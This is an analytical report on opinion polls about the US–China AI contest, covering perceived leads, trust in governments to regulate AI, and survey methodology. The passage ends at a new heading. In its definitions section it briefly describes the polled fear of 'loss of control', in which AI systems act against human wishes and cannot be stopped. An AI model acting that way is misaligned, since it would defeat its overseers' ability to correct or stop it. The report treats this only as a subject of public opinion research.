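# Whose AI Dominance Do Publics Fear? Opinion Polling in the United States, China, Europe and Elsewhere

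## What "AI dominance" means in opinion polls, and how the polls are made

Polling organisations in the United States, Europe and elsewhere now ask people about the international contest over artificial intelligence (AI), mainly between the United States and China. They ask which country is ahead, whether that matters, and which governments people would trust with the technology.

Dominance is hard to poll on because people in different countries may fear different powers. Suppose that 70% of Americans and 70% of Chinese told a pollster that they feared foreign dominance in AI. Most of the Americans would have China in mind and most of the Chinese the United States, so the two groups would disagree about whose dominance to fear despite the equal percentages. Europeans could have either country in mind, or the American and Chinese companies that, according to Euronews (2026), dominate the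 digital market.

AI dominance is a lead in AI large enough to let one state, company or group impose its will on others. Having the best chatbot for six months would not count. The most obvious candidate is a rival state, but one's own state could also become dominant, as could a few companies, with or without government backing. Some people worry about the AI systems themselves. GZERO Media (2026) reports that many respondents to a poll by Public First, a London consultancy, described scenarios in which AI "takes control". This worry is called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. Power concentration means that AI gives a small group, company or state lasting control over everyone else.

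An actor-neutral catastrophe is an outcome that people regard as disastrous whoever causes it. If an AI system escaped its developers and shut down power grids, people in Shanghai would be no better off if it had come from a Shanghai laboratory. An actor-dependent fear disappears or reverses when one's own side wins. An American who dreads a Chinese army with far better AI than anyone else's may be comfortable with an American army with the same advantage.

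An objection to concentrated power can be actor-neutral or specific to one actor. It is actor-neutral if the person thinks no government should ever hold permanent power over the rest, and specific if they object only to Beijing holding it. A pollster could tell the two apart by changing the actor named in the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Five questions that are easy to confuse

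1. Who is ahead? The answer is a perceived lead, meaning a respondent's belief about which country is now ahead in AI, whether or not that belief is correct. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Americans could answer that the "U.S. is more advanced than China", that China is more advanced, that the two are equal, or that they were not sure.

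2. Does leading matter? Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report a survey of 2,000 Americans by RAND, an American research institute. One item about the development and use of AI read "How concerned would you be if China was the world leader" in that field. Its companion asked how important it was that the United States be the world leader.

3. Whom do people trust? Trust to regulate is a respondent's confidence that a named government or body will control the use of AI effectively. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively".

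4. What would people give up in order to lead? Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, and accepting more risk to do so. To measure support for it, a pollster needs a trade-off question, one that makes respondents choose between two goods. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces an example from the polling company Ipsos and Google, in which people chose between "Advancing science, medicine, and other fields" and "Protecting industries through regulation". *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set safety against innovation, and national against international rules, for people in seven countries. A choice between innovation and regulation is still some way from a choice about racing, for which a lead over a rival has to be one of the two goods on offer.

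5. Which outcome would be a catastrophe? Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people in nine countries how far they agreed that "Unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity."

A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answers to the others. A respondent might believe that China is ahead, care a good deal about it, distrust both governments and still prefer strict safety rules to a faster American programme. This is true even of the two RAND questions, which are similar. The same share of Americans (72%) rated the importance of American leadership and their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more out of 10, but Sargent and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.56 between the two sets of answers. A person's answer to one question therefore accounts for less than a third of the variation in answers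 to the other (0.56 squared is 0.31).

Published summaries can lose these distinctions. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) compares the same answers with the White House's "vision of global AI dominance" and concludes that the public broadly agrees. But the questions were about being "world leader", a weaker goal than dominance, and neither mentioned any drawbacks, so respondents could rate the goal 10 out of 10 for importance without weighing it against anything else. When the same respondents were asked whom they would trust to run very capable AI, the most common answer was "None of the above", and multinational and public-private partnerships ranked above the US government. These answers do not fit well with a simple demand for national supremacy. The Public First poll also found a difference between perceived lead and trust. According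 to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, respondents in most of the countries put China ahead on capability but did not trust it to the same degree.

Questions about catastrophe need the most careful reading, because their wording can determine in advance whether the fear depends on who dominates. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) described to respondents a "global power imbalance that favors authoritarianism", in which authoritarian governments get radically advanced AI first and enforce their values on the rest of the world. It then asked how much impact "losing an AI race" would have on society. The word "losing" implies that respondents have a side in the race, and the question did not mention that a democracy might win and enforce its own values on others.

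The statement about "unchecked AI development" is better because it names no actor, but a respondent may still think of unchecked development in another country. Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were, if anything, more supportive of its military use, and they suggest that some respondents may see that use as a strategic necessity. Their survey also included the statement that "we risk losing control over our lives" as AI takes over decisions. This is weaker than loss of control in the sense defined above, since someone could agree with it while thinking about automated loan refusals.

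### How pollsters find respondents and count answers

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, builds its American panel this way. It posts invitations to a random sample of home addresses and picks the adult with the next birthday in each household. The method is good but imperfect, since most people decline or drop out. Poushter and colleagues report a cumulative response rate of 3% for their March 2025 survey. Pew corrects for this by weighting, or counting people from under-represented groups more heavily.

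With a random sample, pollsters can calculate the margin of error, the range within which chance alone could have moved a result. At the usual 95% confidence level, it is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. For the 3,605 Americans in that survey, with p at 0.5, the formula gives 1.6 percentage points. Pew's stated margin is 1.9 because its sample design and weighting reduce precision somewhat. The survey found that 44% of Americans trusted their own country to regulate AI and 47% did not. The true shares could plausibly be 42% to 46% and 45% to 49%, so the poll cannot show which group is larger. Margins are much wider for small subgroups. In a larger Pew survey that June, the margin for the 761 respondents aged 18 to 29 was 4.2 points.

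Several of the surveys that include China use a cheaper method, online panels of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, often for a small reward. The pollster sets quotas so that the sample matches the population on age, sex, region and perhaps education. Quotas cannot correct for other differences between people who join panels and the rest of the population, and the panels miss people without internet access. Stanford HAI notes that in one large online survey the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. Some respondents also answer without paying attention. Jungherr and colleagues removed 1,388 people for suspicious patterns such as rushing or ticking the same box all the way down, and another 241 for failing attention checks.

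Organisations often publish a margin of error for these panels anyway. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) gives 3.1%, which is the margin for a random sample of 1,000. Its respondents came from online panels filled by quota, so the figure is best read as a minimum.

Pollsters usually report international results as a median across countries, which is the middle figure when the national percentages are put in order. With 25 countries, it is the thirteenth figure. The median is not weighted by population, so Greece counts as much as India. The Pew study's 25 countries did not include China, so the median of 27% who trust China to regulate AI includes no Chinese opinion.

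Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat people who are unsure. In Japan, 43% of respondents told Pew that they trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 21% did not, and 37% were not sure. Among those who gave an opinion, 67% trusted the EU. When a poll offers no "not sure" option, some of the answers are guesses. This matters a lot for AI, since a third of Americans cannot say which country is ahead.

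Translation causes subtler problems. For the nine-country survey, Ipsos translated a German questionnaire into English and then from English into the other languages, and linguists who had not worked on the translation reviewed the result. Small differences in wording remained. The mainland Chinese version of the control statement reads, roughly, that we may lose control over our lives, while the Taiwanese version reads that we may face a risk of losing it, which is arguably easier to agree with. Such a difference could explain a small gap between two countries, but probably not a large one.

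Even a perfectly translated question can measure different things in different countries. The same survey averaged people's trust in China, Russia and the United States into one index of trust in major powers. Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was 0.78 for that index in France and 0.30 in China. Chinese respondents trusted China very highly and the United States very little, so their average is almost meaningless as a measure of trust in major powers.

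Respondents in China may also censor themselves, giving a safe answer instead of a sincere one. This is a concern wherever criticizing the government is risky, and the Munich Security Conference therefore tells readers to interpret its Chinese results with caution.

### The main survey programmes

- Pew's Global Attitudes Survey covered 25 countries in spring 2025, by telephone, face to face or online depending on the country. It is the main source on trust to regulate.
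- The Ipsos AI Monitor has run every year since 2022. The 2025 round reached 23,216 adults in 30 countries and asked mostly about AI products and their effects on daily life.
- The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries about trust in AI and its use at work.
- The digitalbarometer.international, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, interviewed 1,000 people each in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries in early 2026. Jungherr and colleagues drew on it.
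- The Munich Security Index asks about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including China and the United States, to rate 32 risks.
- The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and Oxford University polled 25,949 people in 21 countries in November 2025 about allies, rivals and world power.
- Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI. China was not one of them, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.
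- Eurobarometer, the European Union's own survey, and eupinions, the source for Kommer, Bohrn and Schmidt (2026), in *Europe’s Call for Greater Independence*, both ask Europeans about dependence on foreign powers.
- The University of Toronto's 21-country survey, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024) presents, deals with job loss, deepfakes and state regulation.

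### The question that nobody seems to have asked

No published survey appears to have asked Americans, Chinese and Europeans, in the same words, whose AI dominance they fear.

The Munich Security Index comes closest to measuring fear of a particular country's AI, but it lists "Autonomous robots/artificial intelligence", the United States and China as separate risks. A German who rates both AI and China as serious risks may be thinking of lost jobs and cheap imports, so the ratings cannot show whether that person worries about Chinese AI. Americans and Chinese did not rate their own countries, so the index also cannot measure whether they fear them.

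Jungherr and colleagues asked people whether three powers, one of them their own country, would "behave responsibly in the world". They also asked the same respondents about the statements on existential threats and lost control, but not which power's AI would be the threat. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump is making China great again* reports which countries people regard as allies and rivals, but the only technologies in its questions about future leadership are electric cars and renewable energy.

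A direct question would not be hard to write. Pollsters could ask all respondents, including US and Chinese citizens, how bad dominance by each of the United States, China, large companies and AI systems themselves would be. Until someone runs that question, any claim about whose AI dominance a public fears is an inference from related questions.

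## Which country people think is ahead in AI

The simplest question pollsters ask is which country is ahead in AI. The answer does not show whether a respondent fears that country's lead or trusts the country. An engineer in Stuttgart who thinks China has the best AI may welcome this after years of dependence on American software, but still refuse to put company documents into a Chinese chatbot.

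### The Public First poll of June 2026

The more than 18,000 people whom Public First surveyed lived in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, according to GZERO Media. (The firm has no connection to Public First Action, a political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.)

In 11 of the 15 countries, respondents saw China as the leader, as Dahlkamp (2026) reported in *People around the world see a winner on AI*. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam, where more than half named the United States. Germans were the least convinced of American leadership, at 23%. Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, gives both sides of the answer for five countries:

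| Country | United States ahead | China ahead | Named neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| United Kingdom | 26% | 44% | 30% |

In Mexico, Canada, France and the United Kingdom, China had the largest share but less than half, so The Next Web is wrong to describe "a clear majority" for China in all 11 countries. Counting countries also gives Singapore the same weight as India. The four countries where the United States came first have roughly 2 billion people in total, and the other 11 have about 1.2 billion.

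Beliefs about who is ahead may partly reflect how people feel about the two countries. In February 2026, Public First polled 10,289 adults online in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. Politico's *Poll: Trump era tilts US allies toward Beijing* (2026) reports that a plurality of respondents in the four allied countries expected China to be the first to develop superintelligent AI. About half thought that China was rapidly becoming a more consequential superpower, a view particularly common among people who said that the United States was no longer a positive force in the world. Annoyance with Washington may have influenced how some of them answered questions about power or technology.

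People can also be wrong about which country is ahead. The Next Web notes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models on technical benchmarks had shrunk to a few percentage points, which still leaves the American models in front. But "ahead in AI" could also cover robots and cheap models, and a respondent who had those in mind could reasonably have answered China.

Public First also asked whose AI models people trusted, and the order was quite different. *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) reports net trust, the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them. Japan came first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8. People trusted models from their own country most. Japan's first place suggests that many answers reflect a country's general reputation, since few people outside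 Japan have used a Japanese chatbot.

A net trust score doesn't show how divided people are. China's −8 could come from 10% trust and 18% distrust, or from 42% trust and 50% distrust. The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so the actual figures are probably closer to the second pair.

Of the non-Americans surveyed, 19% said they did not trust American models, but most people who distrusted them still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. More than three-quarters of all respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, so much of the distrust may be about who can read their data, a far smaller worry than domination by a foreign power. Trust in a country to regulate AI is a separate matter. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that people in a number of countries trust China more than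 the United States to do so.

### Why Pew found the opposite among Americans

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults on 22–28 June 2026, about a week after the first press reports on the Public First poll. 12% said the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% said China was more advanced, 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Among those who picked one of the two countries, a quarter picked the United States, compared with 68% in Public First's American sample.

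The two polls differ by 39 points on the United States and by 12 on China, gaps too large to be due to chance. If Public First divided its respondents evenly, it surveyed about 1,200 Americans, for whom the margin of error would be around 3 points.

The polls' different answer options are a better explanation, but they could account for only part of the gap. Pew let people say that the two countries were "about equally advanced". Public First apparently did not, since its three figures for Americans add up to 100%, so people who saw a tie had to pick a side or say they did not know. Suppose that all 18% who chose "equal" in Pew's poll would otherwise have named the United States, and that enough unsure people would have done the same to lower the "not sure" share to Public First's 25%. The share naming the United States would then be 12 + 18 + 8 = 38%, still 13 points below Public First's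 51%. China's share is even harder to explain this way. Removing the "equal" option gives people who chose China no reason to change their answer, yet 36% chose China with the option and 24% without it.

Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds in the weeks between the two polls, because Public First has found similar American confidence three times. In its *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), just over a quarter of Americans believed that China had already taken the lead in AI, about the same share as a year later. In the February 2026 poll, most Americans still rated their country's technology above China's, including in AI.

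The polls also recruited respondents differently. Pew draws its panel at random, whereas Public First usually runs anonymous online surveys and weights the results to match the population. *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026) describes this method for another Public First poll. People who sign up for online surveys may well use AI more than other people, and most famous chatbots are American.

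Pew's breakdowns allow a partial check on this. Among Americans who use chatbots, 36% put China ahead and 16% put the United States ahead, so China would have led even in a sample made up entirely of chatbot users. It would also have led in a sample of only men (31% to 18%) or only Republicans and people who lean Republican (30% to 17%). The Republican result is notable because President Donald Trump keeps saying the United States is ahead. He said "We're leading China" on the day Pew published the survey, as Seth and Quaggin report in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*.

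Online polls do not always find Americans confident of their country's lead, either. *What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,500 American adults, which the polling firm YouGov ran in late 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. 63% said that China had a technological advantage over the United States. The figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the question asked in which dimensions of power China had the advantage, and it covered technology in general. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that twice as many Americans think the United States leads in AI as think China does.

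The remaining possible explanations are the wording of the question and the rest of the questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) shows that Pew asked which country was more advanced "when it comes to developing artificial intelligence". Press reports paraphrase Public First's question in different ways. Dahlkamp writes of the "dominant AI superpower", Chen writes of capability and innovation, and Wilkins quotes one of the answers as "China is leading". A word like "dominant" or "leading" could make an American think of OpenAI and Google, while "more advanced" might bring to mind news about Chinese engineering. Since a third of Americans are unsure, many of the others probably have no settled opinion and form one from the wording and the preceding questions.

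The AI question may not fully explain the difference, though, because Public First's American respondents were also more confident about their country's power in general. In February, 63% of them expected the United States to keep its dominance for ten years. In the Carnegie poll, 47% said that China had already overtaken the United States in power and influence or would do so within five years, so at most 53% could have expected the United States to stay ahead for ten. Pollsters call a persistent difference between one firm's results and everyone else's a house effect. Here it could come from who is in Public First's panels or how the firm builds its questionnaires, and the published results are not enough to tell which. One way to find out would be to put each firm's questions to a random half of the same sample.

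For now, Pew's figures deserve more weight because Pew used a probability sample, published its exact wording and let people say that the countries were level. Its low figure for the United States also has some support from a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology competition with China. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) reports that only 15% of Americans in that survey were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade. But that question was about the future, and people can doubt that a lead will last while believing it exists today.

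The two June polls do agree on one point. Neither found a majority of Americans who think that China is ahead in AI.

### Whether Americans expect a Chinese lead to hurt them

The Carnegie poll also came closer to measuring fear by asking Americans how their own lives would change if China surpassed the United States in power. More than half (54%) expected no effect and a few expected an improvement, so in total 62% thought their lives would not get worse. Most of the other 38% expected their lives to get somewhat worse, and 14% of the whole sample answered "much worse".

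Chivvis and colleagues conclude that the public would probably not want to bear major costs to prevent China from overtaking the United States. The survey answers do not fully support this conclusion. People often support spending on things that don't affect their own lives, such as the defence of a distant ally, and three-quarters of the same respondents said that American power and influence in the world was important to them. The question was also about power in general, so someone who pictured a larger Chinese economy might have answered differently about a Chinese lead in AI large enough for Beijing to dictate terms to Washington.

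When RAND asked Americans how concerned they would be if China became the world leader in AI, 38% chose 10 out of 10. This result and Carnegie's much lower 14% can both be right, because RAND asked about AI specifically and asked how concerned people would be without asking what harm they expected. A respondent could be very concerned about Taiwan's future, for example, and still expect their own daily life to stay the same.

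The Carnegie results also show that the groups more likely to think China was ahead were less likely to fear a Chinese lead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a Chinese advantage in technology (74% to 52%), as they were to tell Pew that China was ahead in AI (43% to 30%). Yet the share who thought they would be much worse off if China took the lead was 18 points higher among Republicans. Similarly, Americans aged 18 to 29 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to think that China already had more power and influence than the United States (25% to 12%), but less likely to expect their own lives to get worse if China pulled ahead (27% to 52%).

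The groups most likely to believe in a Chinese lead were not the most afraid of it, which suggests that believing in it does not generally mean fearing it. This may be because people who think China has already caught up can see that their own lives have gone on much as before, or because people who dislike China are reluctant to give it credit. Comparisons between groups cannot show what any individual thinks, but the 36% of Americans who told Pew that China was ahead in AI probably include many who are not very worried about it.

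## How far people trust the United States, China and the European Union with AI

Pew's question about whom people trust to regulate AI is the best clue, at least across many countries, to whose AI dominance they fear. Pew counts answers of "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and "none" as distrust.

### What distrust can mean

The question is only a rough guide to fear of dominance, because people distrust governments for different reasons. A Greek may distrust the EU on AI because he thinks Brussels is slow and nobody will follow its rules. A Canadian may distrust Washington because she believes American AI companies write its policies. Someone in Japan may distrust Beijing because they think it controls AI very well for its own purposes and Japan will suffer as a result. Only the Japanese respondent's view comes close to a fear of AI dominance, though the Canadian's might too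 if she expects the companies to end up in charge.

Trust does not rule out fear either. "Effectively" refers to competence, so a person could believe that China will regulate AI effectively and still fear living in a world that China runs.

Pew did not ask people why they trusted or distrusted each power, but a country's answers about several powers give some clues. In the spring 2025 survey by Poushter and colleagues, 58% of Greeks distrusted the EU to regulate AI, 58% distrusted the United States and 60% distrusted China. Greeks had even less confidence in their own country. Most Greeks probably doubt that governments can regulate AI well, as these figures show little sign that they fear one power in particular.

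In Japan, by contrast, 43% trusted the EU and 41% trusted the United States, but only 7% trusted China. A general doubt about regulators would have lowered all three figures, so the gap of more than 30 points must have something to do with China itself. The reason could be China's military, its censorship or its handling of personal data. Pollsters could learn more by asking people who express distrust whether they think the country is unable to control AI, unwilling to, or likely to use it against them.

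### The 2025 survey

Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025. That is about 1,200 people per country on average, so differences of three or four percentage points within one country may be due to chance.

| Power | Median trust | Median distrust | Highest trust | Lowest trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53% | 34% | Nigeria 72%, Germany 71% | Brazil 26%, Argentina 31% |
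| United States | 37% | 48% | Nigeria 79%, Israel 70% | France 21%, Turkey 23% |
| China | 27% | 60% | Nigeria 79%, Indonesia 64% | Japan 7%, Poland and the United States 13% |

Poushter and colleagues conclude that people around the world tend to trust the EU with AI more than the United States or China. Nine of the 25 countries surveyed belong to the EU, so people there were rating their own bloc, just as Americans were rating their own country. The order stays the same in the other 15 countries, where the median share who trust the EU is 53%, compared with 41% for the United States and 32% for China.

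But medians can mislead even when the countries are well chosen. More people trusted the United States than the EU in eight of those 15 countries (India, South Korea, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil), and the EU came out ahead in the other seven. Its biggest leads, of 19 to 29 points, were in Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. So the EU has a strong reputation on AI in much of Europe and in some of America's closest allies, but it is an exaggeration to say that the rest of the world prefers it to the United States.

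The comparison between the United States and China has a similar catch. In the nine middle-income countries, the median was 50% for the United States and 39% for China, which looks like a comfortable American lead. Yet China had the higher figure in five of the nine:

- Mexico (38% to 24%)
- Indonesia (64% to 54%)
- Turkey (32% to 23%)
- South Africa (57% to 50%)
- Argentina (39% to 35%, which may be chance)

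Nigerians trusted the two equally, and the United States led by one point in Kenya and three in Brazil. India was the only country where it had a clear advantage, at 64% to 27%.

Among the high-income countries outside the United States, China was ahead only in Italy, and only by a point. Part of the contrast between richer and poorer countries may come from how Pew interviewed people. It used face-to-face interviews in all nine middle-income countries, but telephone or online interviews in every high-income country except Israel. People may give politer answers in person. This can't be the main explanation, though, since Mexicans and Turks were quite willing to say face to face that they did not trust the United States.

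Distrust of one power often went along with distrust of the other. More than half of respondents distrusted the United States, and more than half distrusted China, in ten countries: Canada, France, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden, Australia and Turkey. In France, 71% distrusted the United States and 74% distrusted China, so at least 45% distrusted both (71 + 74 − 100). Many of these people, if they fear AI dominance at all, could fear it from either country.

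### Age, ideology and populist parties

Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that in 19 countries, adults under 35 were more likely than those aged 50 and over to trust China to regulate the use of AI. One of the larger gaps was in Spain, where 54% of younger adults and 21% of older ones trusted China. In several of the 19 countries, older people were also more likely to be unsure, so some of the gap comes from a lack of opinion rather than distrust.

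In ten countries, younger adults also trusted the United States more than older adults did. In Nigeria, for example, 82% of adults under 35 trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 65% of those aged 50 and over.

Ideology mattered most for views of the United States. In 15 countries, people on the right trusted it more than people on the left did. The gap was widest in Australia (53% to 15%), followed by Canada (47% to 21%). Turkey was the exception, with 16% on the right and 30% on the left trusting it. Donald Trump returned to the presidency twelve days after the fieldwork began, and many respondents were probably thinking of him rather than of any American AI policy.

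The pattern was reversed for the EU, which people on the left trusted more than people on the right did. In the Netherlands, 85% of people on the left trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 61% on the right. People with more education also trusted the EU more in 19 countries. In the United Kingdom, one of the 19, 67% of people with a postsecondary education trusted it, compared with 49% of everyone else.

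Europeans who like right-wing populist parties were less trusting of the EU than other people in their countries:

| Party | Trust in the EU among people who like the party | Trust in the EU among people who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative for Germany | 43% | 78% |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32% | 51% |
| Reform UK | 46% | 63% |
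| Vox (Spain) | 50% | 65% |
| Greek Solution | 27% | 42% |
| National Rally (France) | 38% | 52% |
| Party for Freedom (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% |

Pew found that supporters of all these parties except the Sweden Democrats also trusted the United States more than non-supporters did. It seems unlikely that they compared American and European AI rules and preferred the American ones. Germans who like Alternative for Germany live under the same EU AI law as Germans who don't, and the 35-point gap between them is much easier to explain by what they think of the EU in general.

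### The 2026 survey and the places where Pew asked about trust

Pew covered the subject again in a 37-country survey. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) presents the survey as evidence of growing awareness of AI and, in some places, growing concern. According to The News International, Pew interviewed more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU.

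These medians and the 2025 medians come from different sets of countries. China's apparent gain of 16 points in a year and the EU's apparent loss of 19 may therefore not reflect a change in trust.

In 2026, Pew asked the trust question in only some of its 37 countries, 12 countries and regions according to CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). If seven of these are the middle-income ones, the other five are presumably high-income. According to The News International, the places where people trusted China more than either the United States or the EU were Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. None of these was in the 2025 survey, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

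There may be no earlier figure for the other places either. If Pew returned to all 25 of its 2025 countries, 12 of the 37 were new, which matches CGTN's number. Pew may have wanted to ask the question only where it had not asked it before. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but if it is right, no country has a trust figure for both years, and the two surveys cannot show how trust changed within any country.

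The 2025 data show how much the choice of countries matters. Every row of this table except the last uses the same answers from the same year:

| Countries | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25, 2025 | 27% | 37% | 53% |
| The 16 high-income countries, 2025 | 22% | 36% | 54% |
| The 9 middle-income countries, 2025 | 39% | 50% | 42% |
| The same 9 without Mexico and South Africa, 2025 | 39% | 54% | 44% |
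| The same 9 without India and Kenya, 2025 | 39% | 35% | 36% |
| 7 middle-income countries, 2026 | 43% | 35% | 34% |

Restricting the 2025 sample to middle-income countries raises China's median by 12 points and lowers the EU's by 11. Also removing India and Kenya puts China first and brings all three medians within four points of the 2026 results, so a different set of countries can produce similar results without any change in opinion. Removing Mexico and South Africa instead of India and Kenya gives the United States a 15-point lead over China.

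The median for trust in the United States is so unstable because it depends on a single country. South Africa ranks fifth of the nine middle-income countries, so its 50% is the median, and the next lowest figure is 35%, in both Argentina and Brazil. Removing two countries above South Africa would lower the median to 35%, while removing two below it would raise the median to 54%.

None of this makes the 2026 result wrong, since people in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka do seem to trust China most, and few pollsters had asked them before. But Pew had already found in 2025 that China came first of the three powers in Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and, by a narrower margin, Argentina. The 2026 result therefore looks more like the same pattern in more countries than a turn towards China. To measure a change, Pew would have to ask the question again in Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa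 and Argentina.

Chinese state media made the finding sound broader than it was. CGTN, a state broadcaster, wrote in a headline that China "leads" the United States and the EU, and its summary applied this to all 12 countries and regions together. However, the published medians of 43%, 35% and 34% are for only the seven middle-income countries. If the other five think like the high-income countries of 2025, where the medians were 22% for China and 54% for the EU, adding them would lower China's median and raise the EU's, perhaps enough to put the EU first. CGTN's summary did give the number of places, which many readers of the 37-country headline would not have guessed.

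### Whether trust on AI follows general opinion of a country

According to The News International, Pew senior researcher Moira Fagan suggests that China did well in 2026 because favourable opinions of it have risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, which probably increases trust in it on AI. If she is right, the trust question mostly measures how much people like a country and has little to do with AI.

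Opinions of China have improved. Li (2026) reports in *Global views of China and Xi improve as perceptions of US decline* that China now has a higher average favourability rating than the United States across the 20 countries Pew has tracked over time. People in only six countries still view the United States more positively, according to CNA's *China and Xi are seen more favourably than the US and Trump* (2026). For these results, Pew interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May, according to Deng's *Pew poll finds China viewed more favorably than US* (2026) in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. The gap in China's favour was especially large in several Asia-Pacific and Middle Eastern countries. All the places that trusted China most on AI are in those two regions, which fits Fagan's explanation.

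The 2025 survey offers a better test, because Pew asked the same people about both things. Pew Research Center found that in all 25 countries people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it on AI. The same was true of the United States in every other country, and of the EU in nearly all of them. The examples that Pew published show large gaps:

| Country and power | Trust on AI among people with a favourable view | Trust on AI among people with an unfavourable view |
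|---|---|---|
| Turkey, on the United States | 57% | 12% |
| Turkey, on China | 55% | 21% |
| Poland, on the EU | 61% | 17% |

Pew probably chose these examples because the gaps were big, so they are not typical. The gaps are still larger than those in the published examples for another likely influence, how people feel about AI itself. In Greece, 62% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were more concerned than excited, a gap of 32 points. The equivalent gap in trust in the United States was 28 points among Brazilians, and the gap in trust in China was 24 points among Mexicans.

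Only 46% of Indians told Pew that they had heard or read even a little about AI, yet 81% gave an opinion on whether the United States would regulate it effectively. So at least 35% of Indians, and by the same calculation at least 32% of Kenyans, judged American regulation of a technology they had not reported hearing of. They almost certainly relied on their general impression of the United States, or on whatever they had picked up during the interview, rather than on knowledge of American AI policy.

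However, general opinion of a country does not fully explain whether people trust it with AI. Even among Turks who liked the United States, 43% did not say that they trusted it with AI. The Turkish results also allow a rough estimate of how much popularity matters. Trust in China was 55% among Turks who liked it, 21% among those who disliked it and 32% overall. If everyone either liked or disliked China, these figures imply that about 32% liked it. The same calculation for the United States gives 24%. Had the United States been as popular in Turkey as China was, trust in it would have been about 27% instead of 23%. Popularity therefore accounts for roughly four points of China's nine-point advantage.

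The other five points arise because 21% of Turks who disliked China still trusted it with AI, while 12% of Turks who disliked the United States trusted that country with it. Perhaps those who disliked China thought it was better at controlling technology companies. They may also have disliked China less intensely than others disliked the United States, in which case general opinion explains more than the calculation suggests. Pew's division into favourable and unfavourable views doesn't show how strongly people held them.

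Some publics also trust nearly everybody. Nigeria, for example, had the highest trust figure for all three powers. Across the 24 countries outside the United States, those that trusted the United States more also tended to trust China more, with a correlation of 0.54. This suggests that people did not answer mainly by choosing a side in the US-China contest, which should have produced a negative correlation. Without Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, the correlation falls to about 0.2 but remains positive.

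Fagan's explanation probably accounts for much of the difference between people within a country, but it accounts less completely for differences between countries. It also implies that trust in a country on AI should change more slowly than the country's popularity. In Turkey, people who liked China were 34 percentage points more likely to trust it with AI. If another 10% of Turks came to like China and answered like those who already like it, trust in China on AI would rise by only about 3 points.

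## How far people trust their own government and their own companies with AI

People can also fear domestic dominance, in which their own government or companies use AI to gain control over citizens. An American might worry less about Chinese AI than about a federal agency using American AI to read everyone's messages, or about a few firms in California controlling what the rest of the country can find out.

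Pollsters can easily mistake fear of domestic dominance for doubt that the state can regulate AI well. A teacher in Rotterdam who thinks officials are too slow to deal with deepfakes doubts their competence. A journalist in Budapest who expects the police to trace her sources with AI fears domestic dominance, and she has more to fear if the police are competent. Both might tell a pollster that they do not trust their government with AI, so questions about trust measure this fear only roughly, just as they do fear of a foreign power.

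### Trust in one's own country

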